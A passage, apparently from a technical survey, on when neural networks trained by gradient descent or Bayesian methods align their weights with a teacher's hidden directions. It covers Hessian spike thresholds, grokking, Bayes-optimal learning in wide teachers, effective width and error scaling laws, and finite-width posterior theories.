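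Let δ_NN(t) be the smallest δ at which the equation has such a solution after t steps. The overall threshold δ_NN is its limit for large t. Above the threshold, the squared overlap between the spike's eigenvector and u converges to

1 / (1 + χ′(λ) E[δD²z²/(δ + Dχ(λ))²]),

where χ′(λ) is the average of 1/(x − λ)² over the bulk. This alignment coefficient belongs to the eigenvector, not yet to the student's weights. It tends to 1 with unlimited data. If the spike emerges from an ordinary bulk edge, where χ′ diverges, it starts from zero, as in the classical BBP transition.

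These formulas apply directly to a single neuron. For a large fixed N and a convex loss, the Hessian splits approximately into one block per neuron, with an error of order 1/N in its smallest eigenvalue. Each block has D = ℓ′σ″(hᵢ) and its own threshold, and δ_NN is the lowest of these thresholds. The thresholds for students with only a few neurons, such as two or five, remain unsolved.

### The test on y = z²

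Montanari and Wang trained single neurons on y = z² with two activations: GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and 9(1 − exp(−z²/9)), which is close to z² for small z and levels off at 9. They used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond. This loss keeps D bounded, so a few extreme labels cannot stretch the bulk without limit.

The predicted threshold rises during the first steps:

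| Activation | δ_NN(0) | δ_NN(10) | Limit δ_NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 4.35 | 5.85 | about 6.0 |
| Quadratic-like | 2.0 | 3.2 | about 3.6 |

Montanari and Wang estimated the limits by fitting a curve to the values from the first 25 steps and extrapolating. The rise means that early training makes the Hessian less informative. At δ = 5, for example, the Hessian at a GeLU neuron's starting point has a downhill direction correlated with u, but this direction disappears as the neuron overfits.

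The simulations used d = 1000, 2000, 3000 and 4000, with 60 runs for each dimension and sample ratio and at most about 1000 steps per run. A run counted as a success if the final overlap, ignoring its sign, was at least 1/2. The success rate rose from near zero to near one around δ = 6 for GeLU and around 3.6 for the quadratic-like activation, and the final overlap rose from near 0 to near 1 at the same values of δ.

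The agreement is good, but these dimensions are too small to determine the limit precisely. The theory assumes that overfitting finishes long before the overlap has grown for about log d steps, and log d rises only from 6.9 to 8.3 between d = 1000 and d = 4000. At these sizes a neuron can start to align while the threshold is still at its lower early value, which would move the observed transition below δ_NN. The cap on the number of steps pushes the observed transition upward, because alignment becomes very slow just above the threshold.

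Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, had found the early effect in the same problem using a loss that measures errors relative to the size of the label. In their calculation, the Hessian at a random start has a downhill direction correlated with u for δ above 1.13. This direction rotates away from u during descent, and a downhill direction correlated with u remains at the end only for δ above 6.55. Between these values an infinitely large system gets trapped, but a run at d = 2048 and δ = 3.1 still reached u because it escaped before the useful direction disappeared. They expect this finite-size effect to fade only logarithmically with d.

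### Why gradient descent needs more data than the best methods

For y = z², no method achieves weak recovery below δ = 1/2, and the best known efficient method achieves it at any δ above 1/2. A GeLU neuron therefore needs about twelve times the minimum amount of data, and the quadratic-like neuron needs about seven times.

The efficient method computes the leading eigenvector of a matrix Σ T(yᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ, where the label transformation T is chosen to make u as easy to detect as possible. Montanari and Wang show that the spike in the Hessian behaves like the spike in such a matrix, with D in place of the transformed label. But the loss, the activation and the early training steps determine D, which is not optimised for finding u, so gradient descent is in effect a spectral method with poorly preprocessed labels.

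The threshold equations show how much this costs. Write T for −Dχ/(δ + Dχ). Subtracting the equation for the bulk from the equation for the spike gives

E[T(z² − 1)] = 1/δ,

and a point below the bulk must also satisfy E[T²] ≤ 1/δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of E[T(z² − 1)] is at most E[T²] times E[(z² − 1)²]. The last factor is 2, so 1/δ² ≤ 2/δ, and therefore δ ≥ 1/2.

Reaching this bound requires T = y − 1, which makes D proportional to 1/y − 1. Samples with labels near zero would then receive enormous weight, which makes sense because such a label means that x is almost perpendicular to u. A Hessian with bounded D cannot assign such weights. If the generative exponent is above 2, then E[z² − 1 | y] = 0, so the left side of the same equation is zero and no value of δ produces an informative spike.

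The initialisation also changes the preprocessing. If the activation is quadratic near zero and the initial weights are extremely small, the student's output is practically zero during the early steps. For the Huber loss used here, D is then a constant times −min(y, 1), and solving the two equations gives a threshold of about 2.1. This is below the 3.6 for the quadratic-like neuron with initial weights of length one, but still four times the minimum.

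Montanari and Wang also tested a spectral initialisation, starting GeLU neurons from the eigenvector of the optimally preprocessed matrix. This lowered the required sample ratio by a factor of about five, to roughly 1.2. Most of the gap between gradient descent and the threshold of 1/2 therefore comes from the search for u, not the later refinement. Part of the remaining gap arises because 1/2 is the threshold for any non-zero overlap, while the simulations required an overlap of at least 0.5.

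The extra data can be avoided even from a random start. *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (2026) proves that approximate message passing, an iterative method, reaches the sharp thresholds for both weak and strong recovery from such a start. This version makes full use of how the labels were generated, which ordinary gradient descent on a GeLU neuron does not.

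### Late generalisation

In grokking, a network starts to perform well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. According to *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), the prominent explanation is that the network begins in a nearly linear regime and learns features only later. The theory of Montanari and Wang quantifies this for hard directions by predicting the sample ratios at which the delay occurs and how it changes with δ.

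Their main example is a single GeLU neuron trained on y = z² with d = 5000 and δ = 17.5 (87,500 samples). The training loss falls first, while the test loss stays near its initial value and the overlap with u stays near zero. After about 80 steps, the overlap rises towards 1 and the gap between the two losses closes. Both losses settle at about 0.6 instead of zero because one GeLU neuron cannot reproduce z² for both signs of z. The example therefore shows the delayed generalization of grokking, but not the near-perfect fit to the training data that usually comes first.

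Runs at other sample ratios, with d = 5000 and learning rate 0.5, follow the predicted pattern:

- At δ = 5, below the threshold, the overlap stays near zero throughout.
- At δ = 10, the late rise comes after about 300 steps.
- At δ = 15, it comes after about 100 steps.
- At δ = 50, the neuron aligns quickly and the gap between training and test loss is negligible.

The delay is longest just above δ_NN because the spike has barely left the bulk, so the overlap with u grows only slightly faster than the noise. Far above the threshold, the neuron has too much data to overfit more than slightly. If the student trained on fresh samples, this kind of grokking would not appear, because there would be no fixed training set to overfit.

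A late drop in test loss does not by itself show that weights have aligned. *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (2026) describes earlier work that found the same delay in models with fixed features, where weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) slowly removes the memorised part. In a teacher-student model, measuring the overlap between the learned weights and the teacher directions distinguishes alignment from this effect.

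### From the Hessian to the escape

Montanari and Wang prove their results on the Hessian for any fixed number of steps t as n and d tend to infinity. Their result for large t lets t grow only after n and d have tended to infinity, and it assumes that the neurons' inputs on the training samples converge. Neither theorem covers the escape towards u, which takes about log d steps. They conjecture that the spike controls the escape, so that gradient descent learns the hard direction above δ_NN and fails below it. Their simulations support this, but a proof would have to follow the weights for a number of steps that grows with d.

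*Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence from a random start to u in a special case, where the teacher and student are single neurons with the same activation, z² cut off at a large constant. Starting from extremely small weights, full-batch descent on the squared loss recovers u exactly, up to sign, with a number of samples proportional to d and about log d steps. While the weights are small, each step approximately multiplies them by a fixed matrix, and the BBP spike of that matrix turns them towards u. This is the kind of escape that Montanari and Wang conjecture. The theorem does not specify the constant in front of d, so it cannot confirm a value such as 3.6.

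Kovačević and colleagues prove that, without the cut-off, full-batch training fails whenever n grows more slowly than d log d. Their result is for a student that maximises the correlation between its outputs and the labels while its weights keep length one. The weights converge to the leading eigenvector of (2/n) Σ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. With plenty of data, this matrix has an eigenvalue of 6 along u and 2 in every other direction. But a single sample contributes an eigenvalue of about 2yᵢ/δ along its own input, and the largest of n labels is roughly 2 log n. Unless δ grows like log n, the leading eigenvector therefore follows the inputs with the largest labels instead of u. Reusing data removes the factor log d only if the loss or the activation limits the influence of extreme labels.

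Statistical physicists had proposed the spike mechanism earlier. In simulations from *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020), the loss for y = z² stalled on a plateau and fell again once an isolated eigenvalue had left the bulk of the Hessian. Montanari and Wang consider this picture correct, but they note that the physics calculations rely on an assumption about which states descent reaches and are not exact in general, even in the limit.

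Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026) tested the mechanism in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* by counting the local minima of the loss, again with errors measured relative to the label. They predict that, among minima with zero overlap with u, those with the highest loss acquire a downhill direction correlated with u at δ = 2.76, and those with the lowest loss at δ = 4.39. The count of minima doesn't account for these isolated directions and falls to zero only at about δ = 7.5.

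To limit finite-size effects at d = 512, Maillard and colleagues held the overlap fixed during the first part of training and then released it. When the overlap was held at zero, descent began to succeed close to the point where the most common minima become unstable, as the spike mechanism predicts. The agreement was less exact at larger starting overlaps. In the minima where descent got stuck, the student overfit, matching the training labels closely even at zero overlap with u.

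For students with several neurons, the evidence comes mostly from simulations. With five GeLU neurons, Montanari and Wang found the transition near δ = 3.5 instead of 6, measuring alignment by the best-aligned neuron. When they increased the width from 4 neurons to 12, with N = d/100, the transition moved slightly towards larger δ. They could not test widths large enough to check their large-N theory. *Overparametrization bends the landscape* (2025) calculates that extra neurons can lower the transition in the initial Hessian as far as the weak-recovery threshold. But for a single neuron, the initial Hessian was more informative than the later one, so this result does not show how much data a wide student needs after it has begun to overfit.

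## How much alignment can the data support when the teacher is wide?

The threshold of δ = 1/2 for y = z² limits every possible method, but it applies to a single target direction. A similar limit exists for a wide teacher, whose number of neurons k grows in proportion to d. Write the teacher as

y = v₁σ(u₁·x) + … + v_kσ(u_k·x) + noise of variance Δ,

where vᵢ is the output weight of the neuron with target direction uᵢ. To find the limit, researchers study a Bayes-optimal learner. It knows the activation, the noise level, the output weights and the distribution that produced the target directions, but not the directions themselves. From the data it works out the posterior, which gives a probability to every possible set of directions, and it predicts the average output over the posterior. No other method has a lower expected squared error.

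In this section, the alignment coefficient q is the overlap between a target direction and the matching weight vector in one random draw from the posterior. For a single neuron, averaging many draws gives a better estimate of the direction, whose overlap with the target is √q.

A count of information shows why n must grow like kd. If the teacher's output has variance 1, a noisy label carries at most ½ ln(1 + 1/Δ) units of information. An overlap of q with every target direction requires at least ½ ln(1/(1 − q)) units for each of the kd weights. Therefore

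n/(kd) ≥ ln(1/(1 − q)) / ln(1 + 1/Δ).

For Δ = 0.1 and q = 0.645, the learner needs at least 0.43kd samples. Fewer are enough if a small number of neurons produce most of the output, because the learner can then ignore the others.

### Combinations first, individual neurons later

When the sample size n is of order kd, learning has two phases. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) finds that the student matches only certain combinations of the teacher's weights until n passes a critical value, after which it aligns with the teacher's individual neurons.

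The Hermite expansion of the teacher explains the two phases. The linear parts of all the neurons depend on a single vector, s = v₁u₁ + … + v_ku_k, which has only d entries, so the data determine it almost perfectly. The quadratic parts depend on the matrix v₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + v_ku_ku_kᵀ, which has about d²/2 distinct entries. The learner can partly estimate this matrix because n is also of order d². The cubic parts depend on an array with about d³/6 distinct entries, far too many to estimate one by one. These entries all come from the same kd weights, but the learner can use that fact only once it has begun to find the weights, so until then the cubic and higher parts act as noise.

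In the first phase, the overlap with every individual target direction tends to zero as d grows. The error does not depend on the distribution of the teacher's weights, and in simulations, teachers with weights of ±1 gave the errors predicted for Gaussian weights. To locate the transition, Barbier and colleagues compare two solutions of their equations, one with zero overlaps and one with positive overlaps. The transition occurs where the one with positive overlaps begins to hold more of the posterior probability.

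For tanh, which has no quadratic part, the error stays flat once the learner has recovered s, then drops suddenly at the transition. For ReLU, the error falls gradually before the transition as the learner improves its estimate of the quadratic matrix.

Neurons with large output weights align first. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, tested this with k = d/2 and output weights proportional to ±3 and ±1. The neurons with the larger weights aligned at the first transition, and for the activation tanh(2z), the others aligned at about n = 5d². If the output weights vary continuously, the theory predicts an endless sequence of transitions.

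### Why quadratic activations hide the neurons

Rotating the neurons of a quadratic teacher with equal output weights, as in the earlier example of x₁² + x₂², leaves the labels unchanged. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* why even unlimited computing power cannot resolve this ambiguity. With Gaussian weights, every rotated version has the same probability under the prior and therefore under the posterior. A random draw from the posterior has an overlap of only about 1/√k with any one teacher neuron.

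A small hint about the weights would not help, because a rotation of k vectors has about k²/2 free parameters, which is comparable to the number of weights. The same argument applies when half the output weights are +1 and half are −1, because the neurons can still rotate within each half. Barbier and colleagues extend the argument to continuous output weights by grouping neurons whose weights are nearly equal.

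The symmetry disappears if the teacher's weights are all ±1, since most rotations would turn them into other numbers, or if the activation contains any term beyond the quadratic one. If a few directions have clearly different strengths, they appear as separate eigenvectors of the quadratic matrix, which is how individual directions can be identified in the power-law teachers of Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues.

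The quadratic case also exposes a weakness in the general formulas. For Gaussian weights and k below about d, solving them numerically gives positive overlaps, while a rigorous result for this activation agrees with the zero-overlap solution. The two solutions differ by at most about 1% in the quantity that decides between them, so numerical error may explain the disagreement. Barbier and colleagues did not expect their formulas to be exact, but in *Statistical physics of deep learning* they conjecture that the formulas are exact for activations without a quadratic part, and give a partial proof.

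### Signal and noise for one neuron

*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) studies activations without a quadratic part and derives simpler equations for them. The target directions are perpendicular, and the output weights are scaled so that their squares sum to 1. These weights can otherwise follow any pattern, including one in which a few neurons dominate.

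Their argument isolates one neuron at a time. Subtract from every label the learner's best estimate of what the other neurons contribute. The remaining uncertainty about those neurons acts as extra noise, with a variance close to the learner's prediction error ε. What is left is a single neuron with output weight vᵢ, observed through noise of variance Δ + ε. Its signal-to-noise ratio is

λᵢ = (n/d)vᵢ² / (Δ + ε).

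The overlap qᵢ is the value of q between 0 and 1 that maximises

λᵢg(q) + q + ln(1 − q).

Here g(q) = α₁²q + α₂²q² + α₃²q³ + … is the average product of the outputs of two neurons with overlap q, for an activation with mean zero. The term λᵢg(q) rewards agreement with the labels. The other two terms are a penalty for how few directions lie close to any given one.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

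q/(1 − q) = λᵢg′(q).

The left side is the precision of the weight estimates needed for overlap q. The right side is the precision the labels provide. A label is informative about a weight only to the extent that the learner can estimate the neuron's slope σ′ on that input, and g′(q) is the mean square of its best estimate. A higher overlap therefore makes the same labels more informative.

The linear part of the activation must be treated separately. With g(q) = q, the maximum is at q = λ/(1 + λ), so a single neuron would have a positive overlap at any signal-to-noise ratio. In a wide teacher, the linear parts combine into the vector s, which overlaps only slightly with each target direction (0.1 for 100 equal output weights). Nguyen and Barbier show that, since n is much larger than d, the average of yx recovers s with vanishing error. The learner can then subtract the linear part, which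 leaves the same problem as if the activation had none. All the formulas below therefore use g without its linear term. For tanh(2z), this removes 84% of the variance of a neuron's output and leaves g(1) ≈ 0.10.

The derivation is heuristic. It assumes that the leftover output of the other neurons behaves like independent Gaussian noise, that each overlap settles to a fixed value, and that overlaps between non-matching neurons are of order 1/√d. Nguyen and Barbier prove only the last of these assumptions, and only for equal output weights.

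### The jump, worked through

Take the activation (z³ − 3z)/√6, for which g(q) = q³. For small q the function to maximise is approximately λq³ − q²/2, which is negative just above q = 0. Zero is therefore always a local maximum. Any other candidate must satisfy q(1 − q) = 1/(3λ), which has solutions only for λ ≥ 4/3. The larger one,

q = ½(1 + √(1 − 4/(3λ))),

is a second local maximum. It becomes the higher of the two when λ reaches the smallest value of (−q − ln(1 − q))/q³, which is 1.46, at q = 0.645. The overlap therefore jumps from 0 to 0.645 at λ ≈ 1.46.

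For comparison, suppose that g(q) = q², as for a single neuron with the activation (z² − 1)/√2, whose direction the data can determine only up to sign. Near zero the function is now approximately (λ − ½)q², so q = 0 stops being a maximum once λ exceeds 1/2. The maximum is then at q = 1 − 1/(2λ), which rises continuously from zero as λ increases. This has the same form as the squared overlap 1 − 1/θ² in the BBP transition, with θ² = 2λ.

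| λ | q for g = q³ | q for g = q² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 5.0 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The quadratic column describes a single neuron. In a wide teacher, the quadratic parts of different neurons mix, so the formula does not apply. Simulations of single neurons at d = 1000 showed all three kinds of behaviour: no threshold for ReLU, a continuous rise for |z|, and a jump for tanh(2z) without its linear part.

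### Solving for all the neurons together

Each overlap depends on the error ε, and the error depends on all the overlaps:

ε = v₁²(g(1) − g(q₁)) + … + v_k²(g(1) − g(q_k)).

Given a guess for ε, one can calculate every λᵢ and qᵢ and check whether they give back the same ε. The system therefore reduces to one equation in one unknown, which a computer solves quickly.

The threshold for λ is the same for every neuron, but λᵢ is proportional to vᵢ². As n grows, the neurons therefore cross the threshold one at a time, in order of output weight, and each crossing produces a jump in overlap and a small drop in error. For example, let g(q) = q³, k = 100 and Δ = 0.04, with vᵢ proportional to 1/i. Solving the equations gives these transition points:

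| Neuron | n/d at its jump | n/(kd) at its jump | Error just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 32 | 0.32 | 0.096 |
| 20th | 81 | 0.81 | 0.045 |
| 50th | 325 | 3.2 | 0.015 |
| 100th | 1,050 | 10.5 | 0.004 |

When the tenth neuron reaches an overlap of 0.645, the fifth is already at 0.94, because its signal-to-noise ratio is four times as high.

The jumps merge when many neurons have the same output weight, and the equations can then have several solutions. Nguyen and Barbier give an example with g(q) = q³, equal output weights, Δ = 0.02 and n = 1.07kd. The common overlap can be 0, about 0.72 or about 0.88. To choose between solutions, they propose maximising

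−(n/d) ln(Δ + ε) + the sum of qᵢ + ln(1 − qᵢ) over all neurons.

They describe this expression as an educated guess based on the earlier theory. In the example it selects zero overlap.

This choice affects their formula for the first transition, which is n = λ_c kd(Δ + g(1)) for equal output weights, where λ_c is the threshold. The formula gives 1.48kd in the example, but the proposed expression already selects the aligned solution at 1.11kd, where the overlap jumps to about 0.94 and the error falls from 1 to 0.18. The formula gives a higher value because it treats each neuron as if the others were still unlearned, whereas neurons that align together remove noise for one another. The formula is reliable only when the equations have a single solution.

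### Effective width and the two error laws

Nguyen and Barbier call the number of neurons above the threshold the effective width, k_c. Each neuron below the threshold adds its whole variance, vᵢ²g(1), to the error, while each neuron above it adds roughly (Δ + ε)d/n, the usual error from estimating d parameters from n noisy samples. For g(q) = q³, the exact contribution of a neuron above the threshold is between 1.00 and 1.07 times this amount.

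Suppose that vᵢ is proportional to i^(−β) with β above 1/2. The last neuron to cross the threshold has vᵢ² of order d/n, so

k_c ≈ (n/d)^(1/(2β)),

up to a constant, until k_c reaches k. The neurons still below the threshold add an error of at most the same order as the learned ones. In total,

ε ≈ k_c d/n.

While the learner is still finding new neurons, the error falls like n^(1/(2β) − 1), because some of the extra data goes into estimating those neurons. Once it has found them all, which takes on the order of k^(2β)d samples, the error falls like 1/n. For β = 1, halving the error takes four times as much data in the first phase and twice as much in the second.

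The neurons below the threshold behave like label noise. The data are therefore no more useful than data from a smaller teacher with k_c neurons and noisier labels, which suggests that a smaller student could be enough.

### What the simulations test

Nguyen and Barbier checked the predicted overlaps at d = 200 and k = 100 with the activation tanh(2z). They drew weights from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients. The measured overlaps matched the predictions when the output weights differed by a factor of at most 2.5, when they followed a power law, and when they decreased exponentially.

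However, each run started with the first k_c weight vectors equal to the teacher's and the rest random, because the sampler can take exponentially long from a fully random start. The test therefore confirms the size of the overlaps but not the effective width. In the worked example, a sampler that starts at the teacher could stay aligned down to λ = 1.33, although the true transition is at 1.46.

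They also trained students of various widths with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, on a teacher with β = 1 and Δ = 0.01. With n = 2kd, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than one of equal width. Students near the effective width approximately followed both error laws, while much wider ones overfitted directions that could not be learned from the data. At large n the error fell more slowly than 1/n because about 5% of the teacher's neurons, those with the smallest output weights, were still not learned. The experiments do not show whether this comes from a basic computational obstacle or from the training settings.

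A learner that improves step by step may get stuck at zero overlap. In the cubic example, zero overlap remains a local maximum however large λ is, so such a learner has nothing to follow at the start. Barbier and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sampled the posterior from random starts, with output weights that took only one or a few values. The error quickly fell to the value predicted for zero overlap and stalled there, and the time to escape grew exponentially with d. Their tests with Gaussian output weights were inconclusive. Online training also needs more data than the Bayes-optimal learner. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, with k = N = d, specialisation in online training takes about d^2.5 samples for tanh and d³ for ReLU, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with order d² for the Bayes-optimal learner.

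### Two hidden layers

With a second hidden layer, learning begins with a larger jump. Nguyen and Barbier study teachers whose two hidden layers have k₁ and k₂ neurons, both proportional to d, and whose activation has no linear or quadratic part. They find that no learner can align with either layer with fewer than order k₁d samples, whatever the output weights. At that scale, the learner aligns with the first layer and with the second-layer neurons that have the largest output weights at the same time.

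Neither layer can align alone, because the learner needs some knowledge of the first layer to predict the inputs to the second, and some knowledge of the second to tell how the first affects the labels. With g(q) = q³ in both layers, a first-layer overlap of q₀ and a second-layer overlap of q₁ explain a fraction q₀⁹q₁³ of a second-layer neuron's output. Even with q₁ = 1, a first-layer overlap of 0.5 explains only 0.2% of the output.

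Beyond the jump, the error is of order k₁d/n for every pattern of output weights, because each first-layer neuron feeds all the second-layer neurons and the learner has to estimate all k₁d first-layer weights from the beginning. For power-law output weights, the effective width of the second layer grows like (n/k₁)^(1/(2β)), which is the earlier law with k₁ in place of d. Posterior sampling at d = k₁ = k₂ = 100 gave the predicted errors, again with a starting point that included the teacher's learnable weights.

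The joint jump depends on removing the linear part of the activation. With an ordinary tanh, the linear part of the second layer passes signals from the first layer straight to the output, so the first layer can align on its own. Barbier and colleagues find that the deeper layer needs more data in this case.

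## How does width change alignment in fully trained networks?

A Bayes-optimal learner knows how the teacher was made, which an ordinary student does not. But long, noisy training also ends in a Bayesian posterior. Suppose that a student trains by gradient descent on the squared error, with weight decay and Gaussian noise added at every step. As Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) explain in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, the weights eventually behave like draws from a fixed distribution, with density proportional to

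(Gaussian prior) × exp(−Σ(y − f(x))²/(2T)).

The sum runs over the n training samples, T is the noise level, and the weight decay and noise together determine the prior. If training runs long enough, the starting weights no longer matter, so the effect of width is easier to isolate.

Write the student as

f(x) = (c/√N) [a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)],

with prior variance 1/d for each entry of wᵢ and 1 for each aᵢ. The constant c sets the output scale. Standard scaling has c = 1, and mean-field scaling has c = 1/√N.

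### Why very wide students keep their random weights

Let r = y − f(x) be the student's average error on a training sample. After averaging over the output weights, each neuron has approximately the density

p(w) ∝ exp(−d|w|²/2 + (c²/2N) J(w)²), where J(w) = (1/T) Σ r σ(w·x).

The first term is the prior, which has no preferred direction. The second favors neurons whose outputs correlate with the remaining errors. At standard scaling, with a fixed training set, J(w) stays bounded as N grows, so this second term shrinks like 1/N. In the limit of large N, the weights keep their random distribution and their overlaps with the teacher stay at chance level.

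The student can still fit the labels through small coordinated shifts, as in the lazy regime, but here the shifts are in its output weights. Its average output matches that of kernel ridge regression. The kernel K(x, x′) is the average of σ(w·x)σ(w·x′) over random weights, so it does not depend on the labels. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (*Lecture notes*, 2026) describe this as the limit of many neurons but few training samples, where no features are learned.

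### How the weights stretch towards the teacher

At finite width the reward remains, and the kernel depends on the data. In the adaptive-kernel theory, a guess for the errors r determines a weight distribution p(w), which determines the kernel. The kernel then gives predictions, and therefore new errors. The solution is the r for which the new errors equal the guess.

One can solve this by hand for a linear student, σ(z) = z, and a linear teacher, y = u·x, with n much larger than d. If the student has learned a fraction A of the teacher's output, then r = (1 − A)y and J(w) = τ(w·u), with τ = n(1 − A)/T. Both terms in the exponent are now quadratic, so the weights remain Gaussian. Their variance is still 1/d in most directions but rises to D/d along u, with

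1/D = 1 − c²τ²/(Nd).

The stretched weights must also produce the output we assumed, which requires A = c²Dτ/d. When the noise is low, A is close to 1, and the two equations combine to

D(D − 1) = d/(c²N).

At standard scaling the right side is d/N, so D tends to 1 as the student gets wider. At mean-field scaling the right side is d at any width. A smaller output scale strengthens alignment because J(w) must be larger to produce the same output. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) finds the same mechanism in deeper networks, where scaling down the output increases the error signal and every layer's kernel adapts more strongly.

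One can also calculate the low-noise posterior for this linear student exactly in high dimension, which gives D = 1 + d/N at standard scaling. The table compares the two calculations for d = 100.

| N | Standard scaling: self-consistent D | Standard scaling: exact D | Mean-field scaling: self-consistent D | Mean-field scaling: exact D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 10.5 | 10.6 |
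| 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

With N = 100, the typical overlap of a neuron with u is 0.14 at standard scaling and 0.32 at mean-field scaling, compared with 0.10 by chance. The overlaps are equally likely to be positive or negative, so their average is zero.

The self-consistent value is too low at N = 100 because the calculation fixes the errors at their averages and ignores fluctuations in the other directions. This agrees with a more general result in *From Kernels to Features* (Rubin, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) that a saddle-point approximation, which keeps only the most probable configuration, is enough at mean-field scaling but needs correction terms at standard scaling.

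Extra variance along u does not always show up in a single trained network. In the exact solution at standard scaling, it stays within the bulk for any ratio of N to d, so the leading singular vector of the weights does not correlate with u. At mean-field scaling, u stands out from the bulk in all three rows of the table.

### A convolutional student

Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects*, found that a linear convolutional network can align visibly with its teacher at standard scaling if it is narrow enough. The input consists of blocks of S numbers, and the student applies the same N filters to every block. The teacher has a single filter w*. Each student filter corresponds to a neuron's weight vector, but because it is shared across blocks, training can combine information about w* from all of them.

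An infinitely wide student loses this advantage because its kernel is the same as a fully connected network's, so it needs about d samples. The self-consistent theory predicts that a student with N filters needs only about √(Nd), which is fewer when N is below d. Naveh and Ringel trained students with up to 3,600 inputs on up to 650 samples, always with n below d. The predicted outputs matched the measured ones more closely as n grew. Naveh and Ringel took one correction factor in the prediction from kernel regression on the same data, so the prediction was not entirely independent of the simulations.

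The covariance of the student's filters contains a rank-one term along the teacher's filter, w*. To leading order, the strength of this term is proportional to d/N, so averaging over many trained networks reveals the teacher's filter at any finite width. In a single network, an outlying eigenvalue should appear only when the number of filters is below a critical value, which is of order d²/S at low noise.

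The predicted critical number for the simulations was 473. Naveh and Ringel found that this was very close to the point where the variance along w* crosses the upper edge of the bulk, but that crossing is a different criterion from the BBP transition. With the random filters' variance set to 1, the transition occurs when the variance along w* is 1 + √(S/N), while the edge is at (1 + √(S/N))². The simulations clearly show an outlier appearing in narrower networks, but they test the threshold less exactly than the agreement suggests.

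### When rescaling the kernel is enough

A simpler theory multiplies the infinite-width kernel by one data-dependent number. For the linear student above, this gives the correct mean output. The teacher depends only on u·x, so multiplying the kernel by D in every direction has the same effect on the mean output as stretching it only along u. *From Kernels to Features* (Rubin, Fischer and colleagues) shows that this equivalence holds for the mean output of linear networks at both output scalings.

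The two descriptions imply different weights. If the variance rises by the same factor in every direction, neurons do not, on average, turn towards u. A theory can therefore predict a student's outputs correctly while failing to predict its alignment.

In nonlinear students, the difference can also appear in predictions. If the variance of the weights along u grows by a factor D, the kernel's response to a cubic function of u·x grows by about D³, but its response to the linear part grows only by D. A single rescaling multiplies both responses by the same number. Rubin, Ringel and colleagues derive the rescaling and adaptive theories from one calculation in *A Unified Approach to Feature Learning in Bayesian Neural Networks*, and identify when the rescaling theory fails to capture feature learning.

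### When a few neurons align strongly

For the cubic teacher z³ − 3z, the correlation J(w) grows like (w·u)³ near zero. The reward in the exponent therefore grows like (w·u)⁶, too slowly to offset the prior's quadratic penalty there. So the central peak of the weight distribution stays almost unchanged, but new peaks can appear far from it on both sides.

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, calculate this distribution for a student with the erf activation. Their formula for the exponent is, with b = (w·u)²,

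−(d/2) [b − C(b/(3 + 2b))³],

where C grows with the strength of the training signal. A new peak becomes as high as the central one when C = 81, at b = 3. The rest of such a neuron's weights still have a length of about one, so its overlap with u is √(3/4) ≈ 0.87. A few neurons occupy the new peaks, and the others stay near chance.

Simple self-consistent theories can predict when a student network begins to learn but underestimate how quickly it then improves. Göring and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 512 neurons on labels equal to the product of a few ±1 input coordinates. Their theory, which treats every neuron as an independent draw from one distribution, roughly predicted the sample size at which learning began, but the trained networks then improved much faster than predicted.

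Göring and colleagues attribute the gap to neurons that start slightly better aligned. These neurons receive larger updates and reduce the errors, which leaves less signal for the other neurons. Weight decay then keeps those other neurons small. When the researchers gave each input coordinate its own adjustable weight variance, the theory matched the measured learning curves.

### How output alignment bounds the error

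Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel define alignment through the student's output instead of its weights:

A = E[f(x)y(x)] / E[y(x)²].

This is not a cosine. It is the amount of the teacher's function contained in the student's output, and a student that outputs 2y has A = 2. Write f as Ay plus a remainder uncorrelated with y. If y has mean square 1, then

MSE = (1 − A)² + (mean square of the remainder) ≥ (1 − A)².

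For example, if A = 0.8, the error is at least 0.04. The remainder can make the error much larger, so A close to 1 is necessary for a low error but not sufficient. In the paper's three-layer and attention experiments, high A coincided with low error.

The next step is a lower bound on the number of samples. Let p₀ be the probability that a random student from the prior already has A near 1, and let E₀ be the mean squared error of random students. Training multiplies each student's probability by exp(−Σ(y − f(x))²/(2T)), which is at most 1, and then divides by the average of this factor, which is at least exp(−nE₀/(2T)). The trained student's probability of being well aligned is therefore at most p₀ exp(nE₀/(2T)). For alignment to be likely, we need roughly

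n ≥ (2T/E₀) ln(1/p₀).

This bound is uninformative as T tends to zero, because a noiseless student may overfit. At moderate noise, Rubin and colleagues use it to estimate the sample size at which alignment begins.

### The cheapest way to align

Calculating p₀ exactly is difficult, so Rubin and colleagues compare a few ways in which a random student could resemble the teacher. The cost of each is its contribution to ln(1/p₀). For a two-layer student at standard scaling and a cubic teacher, leaving out constants, the options are:

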